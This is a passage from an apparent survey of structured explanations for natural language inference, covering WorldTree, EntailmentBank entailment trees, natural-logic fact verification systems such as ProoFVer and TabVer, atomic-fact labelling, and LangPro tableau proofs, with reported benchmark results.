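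All the systems did much worse on facts that shared no content words with the question or answer. The 2020 winner scored 0.69 on facts that shared at least two content words, 0.48 on those that shared one, and 0.29 on those that shared none. The runner-up scored 0.66, 0.49 and 0.31, so the winner's lead came from the easiest facts, and the runner-up was slightly better at the ones that require more than one link. In 2021, the best system's NDCG was 0.820 overall but 0.467 on facts with no shared words. These systems are far weaker than current language models, so their scores are mainly useful for showing which facts are hard to find.

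### Semantic drift

Following shared words from fact to fact often leads away from the question, which researchers call semantic drift. Jansen and Ustalov (2020) give the example of a question about popular varieties of orchard apples. A program looking for facts that share words with the question may find one about popular Apple computers, and the next link could lead to keyboards or software. Each linked pair of facts shares a word, but the chain no longer has anything to do with fruit.

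Drift can also occur when a shared word has the same meaning in both facts. The reference explanation for the question about surviving a forest fire includes "a tree is a kind of living thing." That fact shares "tree" with the fact that trees require sunlight to survive, which also shares "survive" with the question. The sunlight fact is true, but it doesn't help explain why thick bark protects against fire.

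Longer chains are more likely to go wrong. If each link had a 90% chance of staying relevant, and the links were independent, a chain of five links would stay relevant only 59% of the time. WorldTree explanations have about six facts, but Jansen and Ustalov (2019) report that systems typically gained 1 to 5% in performance from combining two facts, sometimes gained a little from a third, and then got worse as they added more.

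One response is to pick one fact at a time and rescore the remaining facts in light of those already chosen. Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2020), in *Autoregressive Reasoning over Chains of Facts with Transformers*, used this method in the system that was runner-up in the 2020 competition. For example, a fact about trees and paper looks irrelevant to a question about newspapers until the system has picked the fact that newspapers are made of paper. However, a bad choice also affects every later choice.

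Another response is to learn from the explanations of similar questions. *Unification-based Reconstruction of Multi-hop Explanations for Science Questions* (2020) ranks facts by combining two scores. The first measures how closely a fact's wording matches the question and answer. The second is higher if the fact appears in the known explanations of similar questions. Suppose a new question asks why a puddle disappears on a sunny day. The general fact about evaporation may not mention puddles or the sun, but it moves up the ranking if it helped explain how wet clothes dry. The second score would not raise a fact about puddles in muddy fields, even if that fact shared many words with the question.

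This method works well for general facts because they recur, and it doesn't rely on a chain of links that could drift off topic. But it can't help find a fact that no earlier explanation has used. In the first corpus, more than half of the facts used appeared in only one explanation. Many of these are specific facts that connect a general rule to the objects in a question, and the system has to find them by matching words.

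### What a shared word doesn't record

Even a perfect ranking would leave the reader to work out how the facts fit together. In the kinetic-energy example, "Temperature is a measure of heat energy" is linked to the fact about boiling because both contain "heat energy". To use the link, a reader has to infer that the rise in temperature means the water has gained heat energy, which is not stated in the explanation. The links also don't distinguish the background fact about molecules from the facts that the answer depends on.

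An explanation can also keep its links after a change that makes it wrong. If the first central fact were changed to state that temperature will *decrease* as kinetic energy increases, it would be false and would be evidence against boiling. But it would still share "kinetic energy", "molecule" and "increases" with the question, and "temperature" with the lexical glue fact, so the explanation would be as well connected as before under the shared-word rule.

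The original explanation also has a gap that its links don't reveal. The answer follows only if the water gets hot enough to boil, and that isn't among the seven facts. Water that warms from 20 to 30 °C gains kinetic energy but doesn't boil. An annotator who had to write down what follows from the two central facts would probably notice the gap, because the conclusion would be either "the water boils", which doesn't follow, or "the water gets hotter", which isn't the answer. Annotators had to write such a conclusion for every step in EntailmentBank, which takes many of its facts from WorldTree.

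## EntailmentBank: facts joined by steps of entailment

EntailmentBank, which Dalvi and colleagues released in 2021, is a dataset of 1,840 entailment trees for grade-school science questions. Its links lead from the premises of a step to its conclusion, whereas WorldTree's links only mark shared words. Annotators wrote a new sentence for every conclusion except the hypothesis.

*Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner* (2022) defines a tree as

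*T* = (*h*, *L*, *E*, *S*)

where *h* is the hypothesis, *L* is the set of leaves, *E* is the set of intermediate conclusions and *S* is the list of steps. A tree is valid if every step holds, in the same loose sense of entailment as in natural language inference.

### Shorter explanations and artificial proofs

Several earlier datasets had explanations that combined facts, but most of these explanations were very short. eQASC adds explanations to QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each hypothesis, it supplies ten retrieved sentences and lists pairs of them that entail the hypothesis, so each explanation is a tree with a single step and no intermediate conclusion. R4C adds explanations to HotpotQA, whose questions require information from more than one text. StrategyQA has questions with unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Dalvi and colleagues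 compare these datasets with EntailmentBank, using averages per explanation.

| Dataset | Facts | Links | Explicit order | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eQASC | 2.0 | 1 | No | Crowd workers |
| R4C | 2.4 | 2 | No | Crowd workers |
| StrategyQA | 2.9 | 2 | Yes | Crowd workers |
| WorldTree V2 | 5.6 | 9 | No | Trained annotators |
| EntailmentBank | 7.6 | 6 | Yes | Trained annotators |

The average of 7.6 facts per EntailmentBank tree includes the conclusions. The average tree has 3.2 steps, each with one conclusion, so about 4.4 of its facts are leaves. The average WorldTree V2 explanation uses more facts than that, so the trees add conclusions rather than more leaf facts.

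Long proofs also existed before EntailmentBank, but in artificial text. In the RuleTaker datasets, a program generates facts such as "Erin is blue" and rules such as "If someone is blue then they are kind", and a system must decide whether a hypothesis is true or false. Two later systems, PRover and ProofWriter, came with versions of the datasets that include a proof tree for each answer. Abzianidze notes that these proofs are easy to score because their structure is unambiguous, but that the sentences are unnatural and have little variety. Crowd workers paraphrased the sentences for one version, but the patterns of reasoning remained just as artificial.

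One advantage of artificial text is that a program can check every step. *JustLogic* (2025) reports checking 7,000 problems with truth tables, which cover every combination of true and false statements. All 27,000 steps were valid, and every problem labelled true needed all of its premises. No program can check EntailmentBank this way, since its steps depend on what a person would typically infer.

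### How annotators built a tree

Dalvi and colleagues drew their 1,840 questions at random from ARC, a collection of 7,787 science exam questions. They trained three graduate and undergraduate students to explain the correct answers. Each step had to be one small inference, such as applying a single rule or joining two facts. The tree had to include everything a young child would need to know and end with a statement that combined the question and its answer.

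For each question, the annotation tool displayed a pool of facts likely to be useful. Two classifiers, trained on WorldTree's records of which facts explain which questions, scored every fact in the store. The tool took the top 20 from each classifier and reranked them. This saved annotators a long search, but it probably also steered them towards facts that WorldTree's annotators had already chosen.

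The annotator dragged promising facts onto a worksheet and labelled each one's role, such as "core fact" or "grounding fact". The annotator then usually built the tree from the leaves up, combining two or more facts, writing down what followed, and using that conclusion in a later step, until a conclusion answered the question. If the pool lacked a needed scientific fact, a detail of the situation in the question, or something similar, the annotator could write it in.

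A different annotator then reviewed each step separately and suggested edits. The process took about 20 minutes per tree and about 600 paid hours for the dataset.

The finished trees have 5,881 steps in total. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have between 3 and 17. Dalvi and colleagues set aside 340 trees for testing, of which 87 have a single step and 51 have six or more. The single-step trees, about a quarter of the test set, have no intermediate conclusion, and neither do the explanations in eQASC.

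### Six kinds of step

Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 randomly chosen steps by the kind of inference they make. The examples below are theirs, slightly reworded.

| Kind of step | Share | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 42% | Light that hits a reflective object is reflected. A mirror is a reflective object. | Light that hits a mirror is reflected. |
| Inference from a rule | 33% | If two species have similar characteristics, they may have a common ancestor. Rhinoceroses and horses have similar characteristics. | Rhinoceroses and horses may have a common ancestor. |
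| Further specification or conjunction | 15% | An animal needs warmth to survive as winter arrives. Thick fur can keep an animal warm. | Thick fur can keep an animal warm as winter arrives. |
| Inferring a class from properties | 4% | A compound consists of two or more chemically combined elements. Sodium chloride consists of two chemically combined elements. | Sodium chloride is a compound. |
| Property inheritance | 4% | An animal's shell is usually hard. Hard things can provide protection. | An animal's shell is usually hard for protection. |
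| Sequential inference | 3% | Translation follows transcription. Transcription takes genetic information from DNA to RNA. Translation takes it from RNA to proteins. | Genetic information goes from DNA to RNA to proteins. |

About a third of the 100 sampled steps apply a rule about the subject, such as the one about common ancestors. With a sample this small, the true share could be about nine percentage points higher or lower.

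Many of the other steps add little. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues object in *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (2022) that trivial premises such as "Green is a color" are common in EntailmentBank. They also found that models could often skip minor steps, such as replacing a word with a synonym, which made many of the problems easy.

Some steps also have conclusions that go beyond what their premises support. If shells are hard and hard things can provide protection, then a shell can protect an animal. The conclusion in the table adds that shells are hard in order to provide protection, which most readers would accept because they already believe it.

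*Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) instead classifies 5,134 two-premise steps by grammar. One annotator compared graphs of the sentences' meanings and labelled how each conclusion was formed, and another verified the labels. In the mirror example, the conclusion replaces one participant in an event with another. In other steps, it replaces a verb or joins the two premises with a connective such as "and". These labels are more precise than the original six, but they describe changes in wording and don't indicate whether the conclusion follows.

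### A tree in full

In one published example, a student leaves a chocolate bar in the sun on a hot day. The question is which property changed as the chocolate melted, and the answer is its shape. The tree below is slightly reworded, and the label beside each conclusion names the closest of the six kinds of step.

```
The shape of chocolate changes when it melts.            [hypothesis, by conjunction]
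├── Chocolate in the solid state has a definite shape.   [by substitution]
│   ├── Matter in the solid phase has a definite shape.  [fact]
│   └── Chocolate is a kind of solid substance.          [by conjunction]
│       ├── Chocolate is usually a solid.                [fact]
│       └── Chocolate is a kind of substance.            [fact]
└── Melted chocolate will have a variable shape.         [by substitution]
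    ├── Matter in the liquid phase has a variable shape. [fact]
    └── Chocolate changes from a solid to a liquid
        when it melts.                                   [by substitution]
        ├── Melting means changing from a solid to a
        │   liquid by increasing heat energy.            [fact]
        └── Chocolate melts in sunlight.                 [fact]
```

The upper branch describes the chocolate before it melts. "Chocolate is usually a solid" and "Chocolate is a kind of substance" combine into "Chocolate is a kind of solid substance", which drops the word "usually". The next step replaces "matter" with "chocolate" in the general statement about solids. Its conclusion is only about chocolate *in the solid state*, so the missing "usually" doesn't affect it. For the same reason, this step could use "Chocolate is a kind of substance" instead, and the tree doesn't need "Chocolate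 is usually a solid". A reviewer who checks one step at a time can easily miss an unnecessary fact like this.

The lower branch describes the chocolate after it melts. It replaces "melts" with the definition of melting, then applies the general statement about liquids to melted chocolate. The sunlight connects the tree to the question but plays no part in the reasoning.

The last step compares the two branches and infers that the shape changes. This doesn't strictly follow, because a variable shape can change but doesn't have to. For example, chocolate that melts in a mould keeps the shape of the mould. The annotation rules require only that a person would accept the conclusion, as someone picturing a bar left in the sun would.

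Even so, the tree is much easier to criticise than a WorldTree explanation would be, because each of these weaknesses is in a particular step or fact. A reader can find it by comparing a sentence with the ones directly beneath it.

### Three tasks of increasing difficulty

Dalvi and colleagues use the dataset to test whether a system can produce a tree for a given hypothesis. The system also receives the question, the answer and a set of candidate sentences for the leaves. It must choose from those sentences, arrange them and write the intermediate conclusions. The tasks differ in how many sentences the system receives.

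| Task | Sentences supplied |
|---|---|
| 1 (no distractors) | The leaves of the reference tree |
| 2 (distractors) | The same leaves and 15 to 20 distractors |
| 3 (full corpus) | The WorldTree facts and the science facts that annotators added |

Task 1 tests only whether a system can combine facts, because it never has to look for them. In Task 2 the system must also ignore irrelevant sentences, and in Task 3 it must search more than 9,000 facts. The first model trained for these tasks reproduced the whole reference tree for 35% of test questions in Task 1, 26% in Task 2 and 3% in Task 3.

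To score trees automatically, Dalvi and colleagues treat the reference tree as the only correct one, though its parts can appear in any order. They consider this reasonable for the first two tasks because a short list of sentences is unlikely to allow another valid tree. But they also show a second valid tree that a model built from the same six facts for the chocolate question.

The full corpus contains many more alternatives, so for each question Dalvi and colleagues removed the few sentences that closely resembled the reference leaves, to stop a system from building an equally good tree with them. This makes the scores easier to interpret but the task less realistic, since a large store of knowledge normally has several facts that would serve the same purpose. Some trees also need a fact about the situation in the question, such as "A ball rolls down a hill", which isn't in the corpus.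 A system has to derive these facts from the question, which the first model couldn't do.

### Objections to the design

Abzianidze objects that EntailmentBank covers entailment but not contradiction or neutral pairs. The exam questions are multiple-choice, but the trees explain only the right answer, so they don't show why the others are wrong. The dataset also has no examples of hypotheses that a system should decline to prove.

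Another objection is the cost. At 20 minutes each, trees for all the pairs in SNLI would take about 190,000 hours of work.

Abzianidze also points out that a tree doesn't explain its steps. Each step is a small inference problem labeled "entailment". Suppose the cat likes the rabbit, and anyone who likes the bald eagle does not like the rabbit. It follows that the cat does not like the bald eagle, but people often find this pattern of reasoning difficult. A tree would show the premises and the conclusion, but not how the conclusion follows from the premises.

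Adding more facts to the tree can't fully solve this, because every new fact becomes a premise in another step that also lacks an explanation. Dalvi and colleagues stop adding facts once each inference is small enough for a reader to accept at once. This rule works well for the mirror, but less well for the cat and the eagle.

Annotators can also name the rule of logic behind each step, as in the human-written proofs that *P-FOLIO* (2024) describes for a set of logic problems. Most of these proofs have five steps or fewer, and 55 have at least 11. Annotators can still misapply a rule they name. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) notes that P-FOLIO's annotators checked one another's proofs, but that the original study reported no systematic test of whether each step follows from the premises it cites. Such a test requires translating each sentence into a formal language,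 so a step can fail because of a translation error rather than an annotator's mistake.

A tree written for a young child is also tedious for an adult, who doesn't need to read that chocolate is a substance. Dalvi and colleagues separate the derivation, which is the full line of reasoning, from the choice of which parts to show a user, because correctness can be judged more objectively than usefulness and research on explanation tends to confuse the two. As an experiment, they cut the trees into single steps and trained a model to explain one level at a time, so that a user could choose which premise to have explained next. The separation makes sense, but it means the trees are not evidence that people find such explanations helpful.

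### Trees and graphs in other fields

Later researchers have applied the same idea to other subjects, often changing the structure to suit the material. *STREET* (Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines the EntailmentBank trees with maths problems, logic puzzles and descriptions of changing scenes, for a total of 19,096 questions. It uses graphs because a calculation often needs the same statement twice. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. The solver needs the April figure to work out the May figure, and again to add the two. In a tree, each statement leads to only one conclusion, so the April figure would have to appear twice.

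A program produced most of the steps in STREET, but annotators worked on 14,730 of them. This took about 1,467 hours, or six minutes per step, almost exactly the same as for EntailmentBank. The work differed, though, because many of the maths problems already had written solutions and the annotators only had to link the parts. Two annotators usually agreed on which links to draw, with a kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

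Sprague and colleagues wrote 100 trees about everyday ethics. Each tree combines facts about a situation with general norms. For example, taking a neighbour's property without permission is stealing, and stealing is wrong. Every norm appears as a premise, so a reader who disagrees with the conclusion can see which premise to dispute.

Leaves can come from a video clip instead of a store of facts. In *TV-TREES* (2024), they are frames and lines of dialogue, and the hypothesis is an answer to a question about the clip. If the answer is wrong, a correct tree must include an empty leaf, which marks a statement that nothing in the clip supports. The empty leaf lets trees handle wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether the clip contradicts an answer or merely fails to support it.

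*Sci-MMR* (2026) links the claims of scientific papers to the figures behind them. One of its graphs has 32 links between a final claim, six intermediate claims, 13 pieces of evidence and four figures. Since all the evidence comes from the figures, at least one figure supports several pieces of it, which a tree doesn't allow. Graphs like these are hard to produce reliably. The project began with 800 papers and obtained usable graphs for 475. Automatic checks then rejected 54% of the candidate tasks, and 235 tasks remained after expert review.

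In law, the trees usually follow an existing argument. For *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), annotators marked passages of court opinions as general rules, analysis of the case or final conclusions, then linked them into trees. They could add intermediate conclusions that an opinion left unstated. *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025) similarly links evidence in Chinese court cases to the facts it is meant to prove, and records the experience that connects them.

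In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) converted about 24,000 court judgments into trees of the opposing parties' arguments and the court's conclusions. They used the trees to grade language models' reasoning on how many of the issues it covers and whether its conclusions on them are correct. A model can lose marks for omitting an issue even if everything it wrote was right.

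Medical explanations often have to rule out alternatives as well as justify an answer. In *CasiMedicos-Arg*, Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024) annotated doctors' explanations of correct and incorrect diagnoses for 558 cases, in four languages. They marked 2,431 links in which one statement supports another and 1,106 in which one attacks another. The attack links capture reasons against a wrong answer, which EntailmentBank leaves out. But support is a weaker relation than entailment, since a fever can support several diagnoses even if the patient has only one of the diseases.

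## Structures built from the two sentences themselves

An entailment tree combines facts until they support the hypothesis, so it can't explain why a premise contradicts a hypothesis. Comparing the two sentences part by part can explain both entailment and contradiction. If the premise describes a novel and the hypothesis calls it a short story, that difference explains the contradiction. Such an explanation consists mostly of words already in the two sentences, which makes it easier for a program to score.

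### Natural logic

Natural logic draws inferences directly from sentences, without first translating them into formulas. MacCartney and Manning built the first program that applied it to pairs of texts. They wanted a compromise between programs that compare wording, which often miss logical differences, and theorem provers, which are precise but fail on many ordinary sentences.

MacCartney and Manning, in *An extended model of natural logic*, describe a method with four steps:

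1. Find a series of small edits that turn the premise into the hypothesis.
2. Predict the relation between the phrases before and after each edit.
3. Work out how the rest of the sentence affects that relation.
4. Combine the relations from all the edits into one for the whole pair.

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) defines the seven possible relations in terms of sets, where *x* is everything the premise's phrase describes and *y* is everything the hypothesis's phrase describes.

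| Relation | Definition | Example (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *x* = *y* | film, movie |
| Forward entailment | *x* ⊂ *y* | girl, child |
| Reverse entailment | *x* ⊃ *y* | fruit, apple |
| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover everything | a novel, not a novel |
| Alternation | No overlap, but they don't cover everything | a novel, a short story |
| Cover | They overlap, and together they cover everything | not a novel, fiction |
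| Independence | None of the above | a novel, a bestseller |

Two edits turn the premise "The girl is not eating fruit" into the hypothesis "The child is not eating an apple."

| Edit | Relation between the phrases | Relation between the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| "girl" becomes "child" | Forward entailment | Forward entailment |
| "fruit" becomes "an apple" | Reverse entailment | Forward entailment |

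Every girl is a child, so changing "girl" to "child" keeps the sentence true. Changing "fruit" to "an apple" narrows the phrase, which would normally break the inference, because someone eating fruit may be eating a pear. But the phrase comes after "not", which reverses the direction of entailment. Someone eating no fruit cannot be eating an apple. Both edits keep the sentence true, so the label is entailment. If neither sentence contained "not", the change to "an apple" would remain a reverse entailment and the label would be neutral.

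Other words reverse the direction, including "if" and "every". *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example "Everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus". If "2 goals" means at least two, this entails that everybody who scored 5 goals received a bonus.

The relations combine according to facts about sets. If *x* ⊂ *y* and *y* ⊂ *z*, then *x* ⊂ *z*, so two forward entailments give another. If *x* ⊂ *y* and *y* shares no members with *z*, then *x* shares none with *z* either, so a forward entailment followed by an alternation gives a contradiction. Some combinations lose information. Two alternations in a row leave the relation unknown. For example, a cat is not a dog, and a dog is not a tabby, but a cat can be a tabby.

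MacCartney and Manning's program had an accuracy of 70% on FraCaS, a test suite of inference problems. Its precision, the share of accepted inferences that were correct, was 89%.

### Checking claims against evidence

Fact verification is a form of natural language inference in which the hypothesis is a claim and the premise is evidence that a program has retrieved, often from Wikipedia. The labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

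In ProoFVer, a language model writes a natural logic proof by going through the claim in order, pairing each phrase with one from the evidence and adding a relation. A finite automaton, a small set of states with fixed rules for moving between them, then converts the relations into a label. It starts at "supported" and stays there after an equivalence or a forward entailment. From "supported", an alternation or a negation moves it to "refuted", while a reverse entailment or independence moves it to "not enough information". In one example, the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel. The relations are equivalence, alternation and equivalence, so the automaton ends at "refuted".

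Krishna and colleagues trained ProoFVer on natural logic proofs generated by a program, because nobody had written any for the 145,449 training claims in FEVER, a dataset of claims about Wikipedia articles. The program aligned the phrases, looked up word relations in databases such as WordNet, and discarded any sequence of relations that led to the wrong label. This left two candidates for 94% of the claims. The program chose between them using records of how FEVER's annotators had altered a Wikipedia sentence to make the claim. When it chose arbitrarily instead, ProoFVer's accuracy on the development claims fell from 80% to 58%, even though every training proof still led to the right label.

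ProoFVer scored 79.5% on the FEVER test claims, about the same as a classifier that used the same retrieval method and scored 79.2%. On Symmetric FEVER, where the label can't be predicted from the claim's wording alone, ProoFVer scored 82% without extra training, compared with 68% for the next best system. After training on similar examples, both systems scored between 85 and 86%.

Some of ProoFVer's errors come from natural logic itself. For the claim that the series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy", it treated "neither" and "nor" as separate negations. These cancelled each other out, so it labelled the claim as supported, although the evidence described the series as a comedy drama. Another claim was that North Vietnam existed from 1934 to 1940, but in the evidence the dates were 1945 to 1976. The two start years formed one alternation and the two end years another, and since two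 alternations leave the relation unknown, the label was "not enough information". The claim is false because the two periods don't overlap, but natural logic cannot represent a range of years.

ProoFVer also needs a lot of training data. Trained on only 32 claims, it was 36% accurate, barely better than guessing. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) reached 64% with 32 claims by turning each relation into yes-or-no questions for a language model, such as whether "was born" is a paraphrase of "Born". A stronger language model raised this to 70%, compared with 78.5% for ProoFVer with its full training set.

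The questions only work if the phrases are the right size. "Was incapable" and "of writing" don't mean much separately, but "was incapable of writing" clearly conflicts with "She also wrote four books". QA-NatVer therefore tries several ways of grouping the words, and its accuracy was almost 8 points lower when it used only one.

QA-NatVer chooses between the resulting proofs by combining the language model's confidence in the relations with its confidence in the proof's final label, given the whole claim and all the evidence. Leaving out the confidence in the label lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. QA-NatVer can select a proof partly because the model gives its label a high score, so the answer doesn't depend on the relations alone.

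A proof can also end in the right label despite containing mistakes. Aly and colleagues asked people to check 114 relations in proofs for 20 claims, and these people judged 88% of QA-NatVer's relations correct but only 63% of ProoFVer's, although the fully trained ProoFVer predicted the correct label more often overall. ProoFVer even gave the wrong relation for about 16% of identical phrase pairs, such as "Highway" and "Highway". Aly and colleagues suspect that it learned shortcuts from the noisy training proofs, which would produce the right label without the right relations.

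The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro, 2025) cites QA-NatVer as an example of the trade-off between explainability and accuracy, and attributes its lower accuracy to the small training set. ProoFVer matched a comparable classifier when it had enough data, which also suggests that the training data matter more than the use of proofs.

TabVer extends natural logic to arithmetic, so that it can check claims against tables. To check that a district has more than 12,000 people, for instance, it asks for the total population, finds the figures for four municipalities and adds them up:

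3,945 + 1,126 + 1,363 + 5,804 = 12,238

TabVer then assigns a relation between "larger than 12,000" and 12,238. It treats numbers as sets, so "about a hundred goals" can include 99. Normally "2 goals" and "5 goals" exclude each other, but where a word such as "everybody" reverses the direction of entailment, "2 goals" can mean two or more.

After training on 64 claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset of more complex claims, TabVer had an accuracy of 71.4%. The best classifier scored 68.0%, and always answering "refuted" would score 61.7%, so none of the systems was far above this baseline. Aly and Vlachos also added 1 to a number in claims that each system had correctly labelled as supported. TabVer still accepted 36% of the altered claims, even though it writes out the arithmetic, while the two systems they compared it with accepted 58 to 63%.

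### Labelling spans and atomic facts

A simpler approach gives each part of the hypothesis one of the three ordinary labels. Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, divide the hypothesis into spans, which are runs of consecutive words. In their example, the premise is "the man in the black wetsuit is walking out of the water" and the hypothesis is "a man in a wetsuit walks out of the water carrying a surfboard". Their model labels "carrying a surfboard" as neutral and the other three spans as entailed. The label for the pair follows from three rules:

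- If any span contradicts the premise, the label is contradiction.
- If no span contradicts the premise but at least one is neutral, the label is neutral.
- If the premise entails every span, the label is entailment.

SNLI has no labels for spans, so training applies the rules in reverse. A pair labelled "contradiction" must have at least one contradicting span, and a pair labelled "entailment" can't have any contradicting or neutral ones.

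The model scored 90.3% on SNLI, compared with 90.8% for the same underlying language model without spans, so the explanations reduced accuracy only slightly. Stacey and colleagues also compared the model's span labels with the highlighted words in e-SNLI, assuming that a span containing all the highlighted words should have the same label as the sentence pair. The span labels were correct 85% of the time, or 88% if the model had trained on the highlights.

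Span labels can expose mistakes that a label for the whole pair would hide. In one example, the premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender, but the model labelled the span "a man" as entailed. However, the model outputs no reason for a span's label, which may still depend on giveaway words.

A span such as "carrying a surfboard" is also hard to judge because it isn't a full statement. An atomic fact, or atom, is a complete statement of one piece of information. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, used a language model to divide hypotheses into atoms. In one premise, two young men climb a tree, and one of them is far out on a limb with a white helmet. The hypothesis is "Two brothers are climbing a tree to get down their Frisbee." Its atoms include:

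| Atom (slightly reworded) | Label |
|---|---|
| There are two people. | Entailment |
| The two people are brothers. | Neutral |
| People are climbing a tree. | Entailment |
| They are climbing it to get something. | Neutral |
| The thing they want to get is a Frisbee. | Neutral |

The pair is therefore neutral, and the table shows which details the premise leaves open. The language model also produced a nonsensical atom, "The thing people are trying to get is down", because it parsed "get down" incorrectly.

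In another example, the premise is that a father and daughter are riding a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is that two men cut grass by hand. Two atoms contradict the premise: that the people are both men, and that they cut the grass by hand. Srikanth and Rudinger label the atom about people cutting grass as entailed. Someone riding a mower down a street may not be cutting anything, so even a very short statement can require the loose, everyday sense of entailment.

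They tested six language models on 1,000 SNLI pairs, comparing labels for the whole pair with labels derived from the atoms by rule. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Model | Whole pair | Derived from atoms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1 | 74.9 |

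These models are well behind current ones, but the loss of accuracy would affect any model, because a single error about an atom can change the label for the whole pair. If a model judged each atom correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would judge all six atoms of a hypothesis correctly only 74% of the time.

Comparing a model's labels for the atoms with its label for the whole pair can still help detect errors. Llama 3 8B's atom labels were consistent with its label for the pair 88% of the time when that label was correct, but only 41% of the time when it was incorrect.

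The effect is easy to miss if most hypotheses have only one atom, because dividing them then makes little difference. Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, divided the SNLI test hypotheses with a different model and found that 89% consisted of a single atom. Deriving labels from atoms lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by only 0.6 to 0.8 points across all the pairs. If the loss came entirely from the 11% with more than one atom, the classifiers were about six or seven points less accurate on those. The two studies also show that people can disagree about what counts as atomic, since Srikanth and Rudinger's method often divides a short caption into six or more parts.

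Huang responded by training classifiers on atoms and replacing the strict rules with a sum. The program adds up each label's probabilities across all the atoms and picks the label with the highest total. On hypotheses with three atoms, the best new classifier reached 87%, up from 77% when trained on ordinary SNLI pairs and scored in the same way. Training on atoms made all three classifiers worse on hypotheses with four atoms, but there were only 25 of these.

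The sum is less sensitive to errors, but it weakens the explanation. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that the premise entails each of two atoms and 95% sure that it contradicts a third. The total for entailment is at least 1.8, and the total for contradiction is at most 1.15. The overall label would be entailment, even though the classifier is nearly certain that part of the hypothesis is false. A reader could no longer work out the overall label from the labels of the atoms.

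When the premise is long, it can make more sense to divide the premise instead of the hypothesis. *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to turn each premise into a list of facts. This changes the rules for choosing a label, because a hypothesis doesn't have to follow from every fact in the premise. The label is contradiction if any fact contradicts the hypothesis. Otherwise, it is entailment if a single fact entails the whole hypothesis, and neutral if none does.

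These rules don't allow facts to be combined, which is the main purpose of an entailment tree. One premise describes an album that came out in November 1992 and peaked at number 23 in the charts. The hypothesis is that it "hit number 23 in 1992", but the list puts the date and the chart position in separate facts. To get around this, Stacey and colleagues also showed GPT-3 the hypothesis and asked for a relevant fact. It wrote one that combined both details, but the explanation doesn't record this as a step. Recording the step would have made a gap easier to notice, since an album released in November could have peaked the following January.

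This method scored 60.7% on ANLI, a dataset of difficult pairs, compared with 58.5% for the same classifier without facts. Applying an ordinary classifier to each fact lowered accuracy to 54.9%, so the gain depended on training with the facts. The method did worse than the ordinary classifier on two of three other datasets.

### Tableau proofs

A semantic tableau is a formal proof that works by looking for a counterexample. To prove a contradiction, a program assumes that both sentences are true and works out what else would have to be true. If every possibility leads to a conflict, the sentences can't both be true. To prove entailment, the program assumes that the premise is true and the hypothesis false.

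Abzianidze developed LangPro, a theorem prover that builds tableaux from phrases close to the original wording. It can prove that "many birds hover high" contradicts "few birds fly". The proof below is simplified.

```
"Many birds hover high" is true.                 [premise]
"Few birds fly" is true.                         [hypothesis]
├── Something hovers high but does not fly.      [possibility]
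│   └── It hovers but does not fly.
│       └── CONFLICT: hovering is a kind of flying.
└── Many birds fly.                              [possibility]
    └── CONFLICT: the birds that fly cannot be both many and few.
```

The split comes from a rule about "many". If many birds hover high, and everything that hovers high also flies, then many birds fly. So if many birds hover high, either something hovers high without flying, or many birds fly. LangPro must check both possibilities, and each ends in a conflict. This proves that the two sentences contradict each other, because no situation makes both true.

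A tableau looks like an entailment tree, but its branches mean something different. In an entailment tree, the statements under a conclusion jointly support it, and removing one can make the step fail. The branches of a tableau are alternatives, and the proof must rule out all of them. The statements along a single branch describe one possible situation. If a branch never reaches a conflict, that situation may be a counterexample.

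The word "or" also creates branches. In the tableau for the pair about drugs that "slow down or halt" Alzheimer's disease, one branch assumes that a drug slows the disease and another assumes that the drug halts it. Both conflict with the assumption that nobody treats the disease with drugs.

LangPro's proofs still depend on relations between words. In the bird example, the proof assumes that hovering is a kind of flying, which is true of birds but not of people who hover in doorways. A tableau makes this assumption visible but doesn't show that it is correct.

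On SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs whose sentences often differ by only a word or two, LangPro had an accuracy of 84% and a precision of 94%. Abzianidze reports only one other logic-based system with this accuracy, and its precision was 84%. He attributes many of LangPro's apparent false proofs to mistakes in SICK's labels. An ordinary neural classifier scored 85.5% in Stacey and colleagues' 2022 tests, so LangPro's advantage is that it produces a proof.

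Since LangPro builds proofs automatically, Abzianidze proposes using them to make datasets of explanations, in four levels of detail:

- The word relations a proof needs, such as "hover" being a kind of "fly" and "many" excluding "few".
- Those relations, along with the inference rules used.
- The shape of the proof, with the original words at each node but no rule names.
- The complete proof.

A list of word relations is sometimes not enough to explain an inference. "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly", but the inference depends only on "not", "all" and "some", so the list would be empty. The more detailed levels include the rules or steps behind the inference. All four levels are easy to score because each part refers to particular words in the pair and has no free wording to compare.

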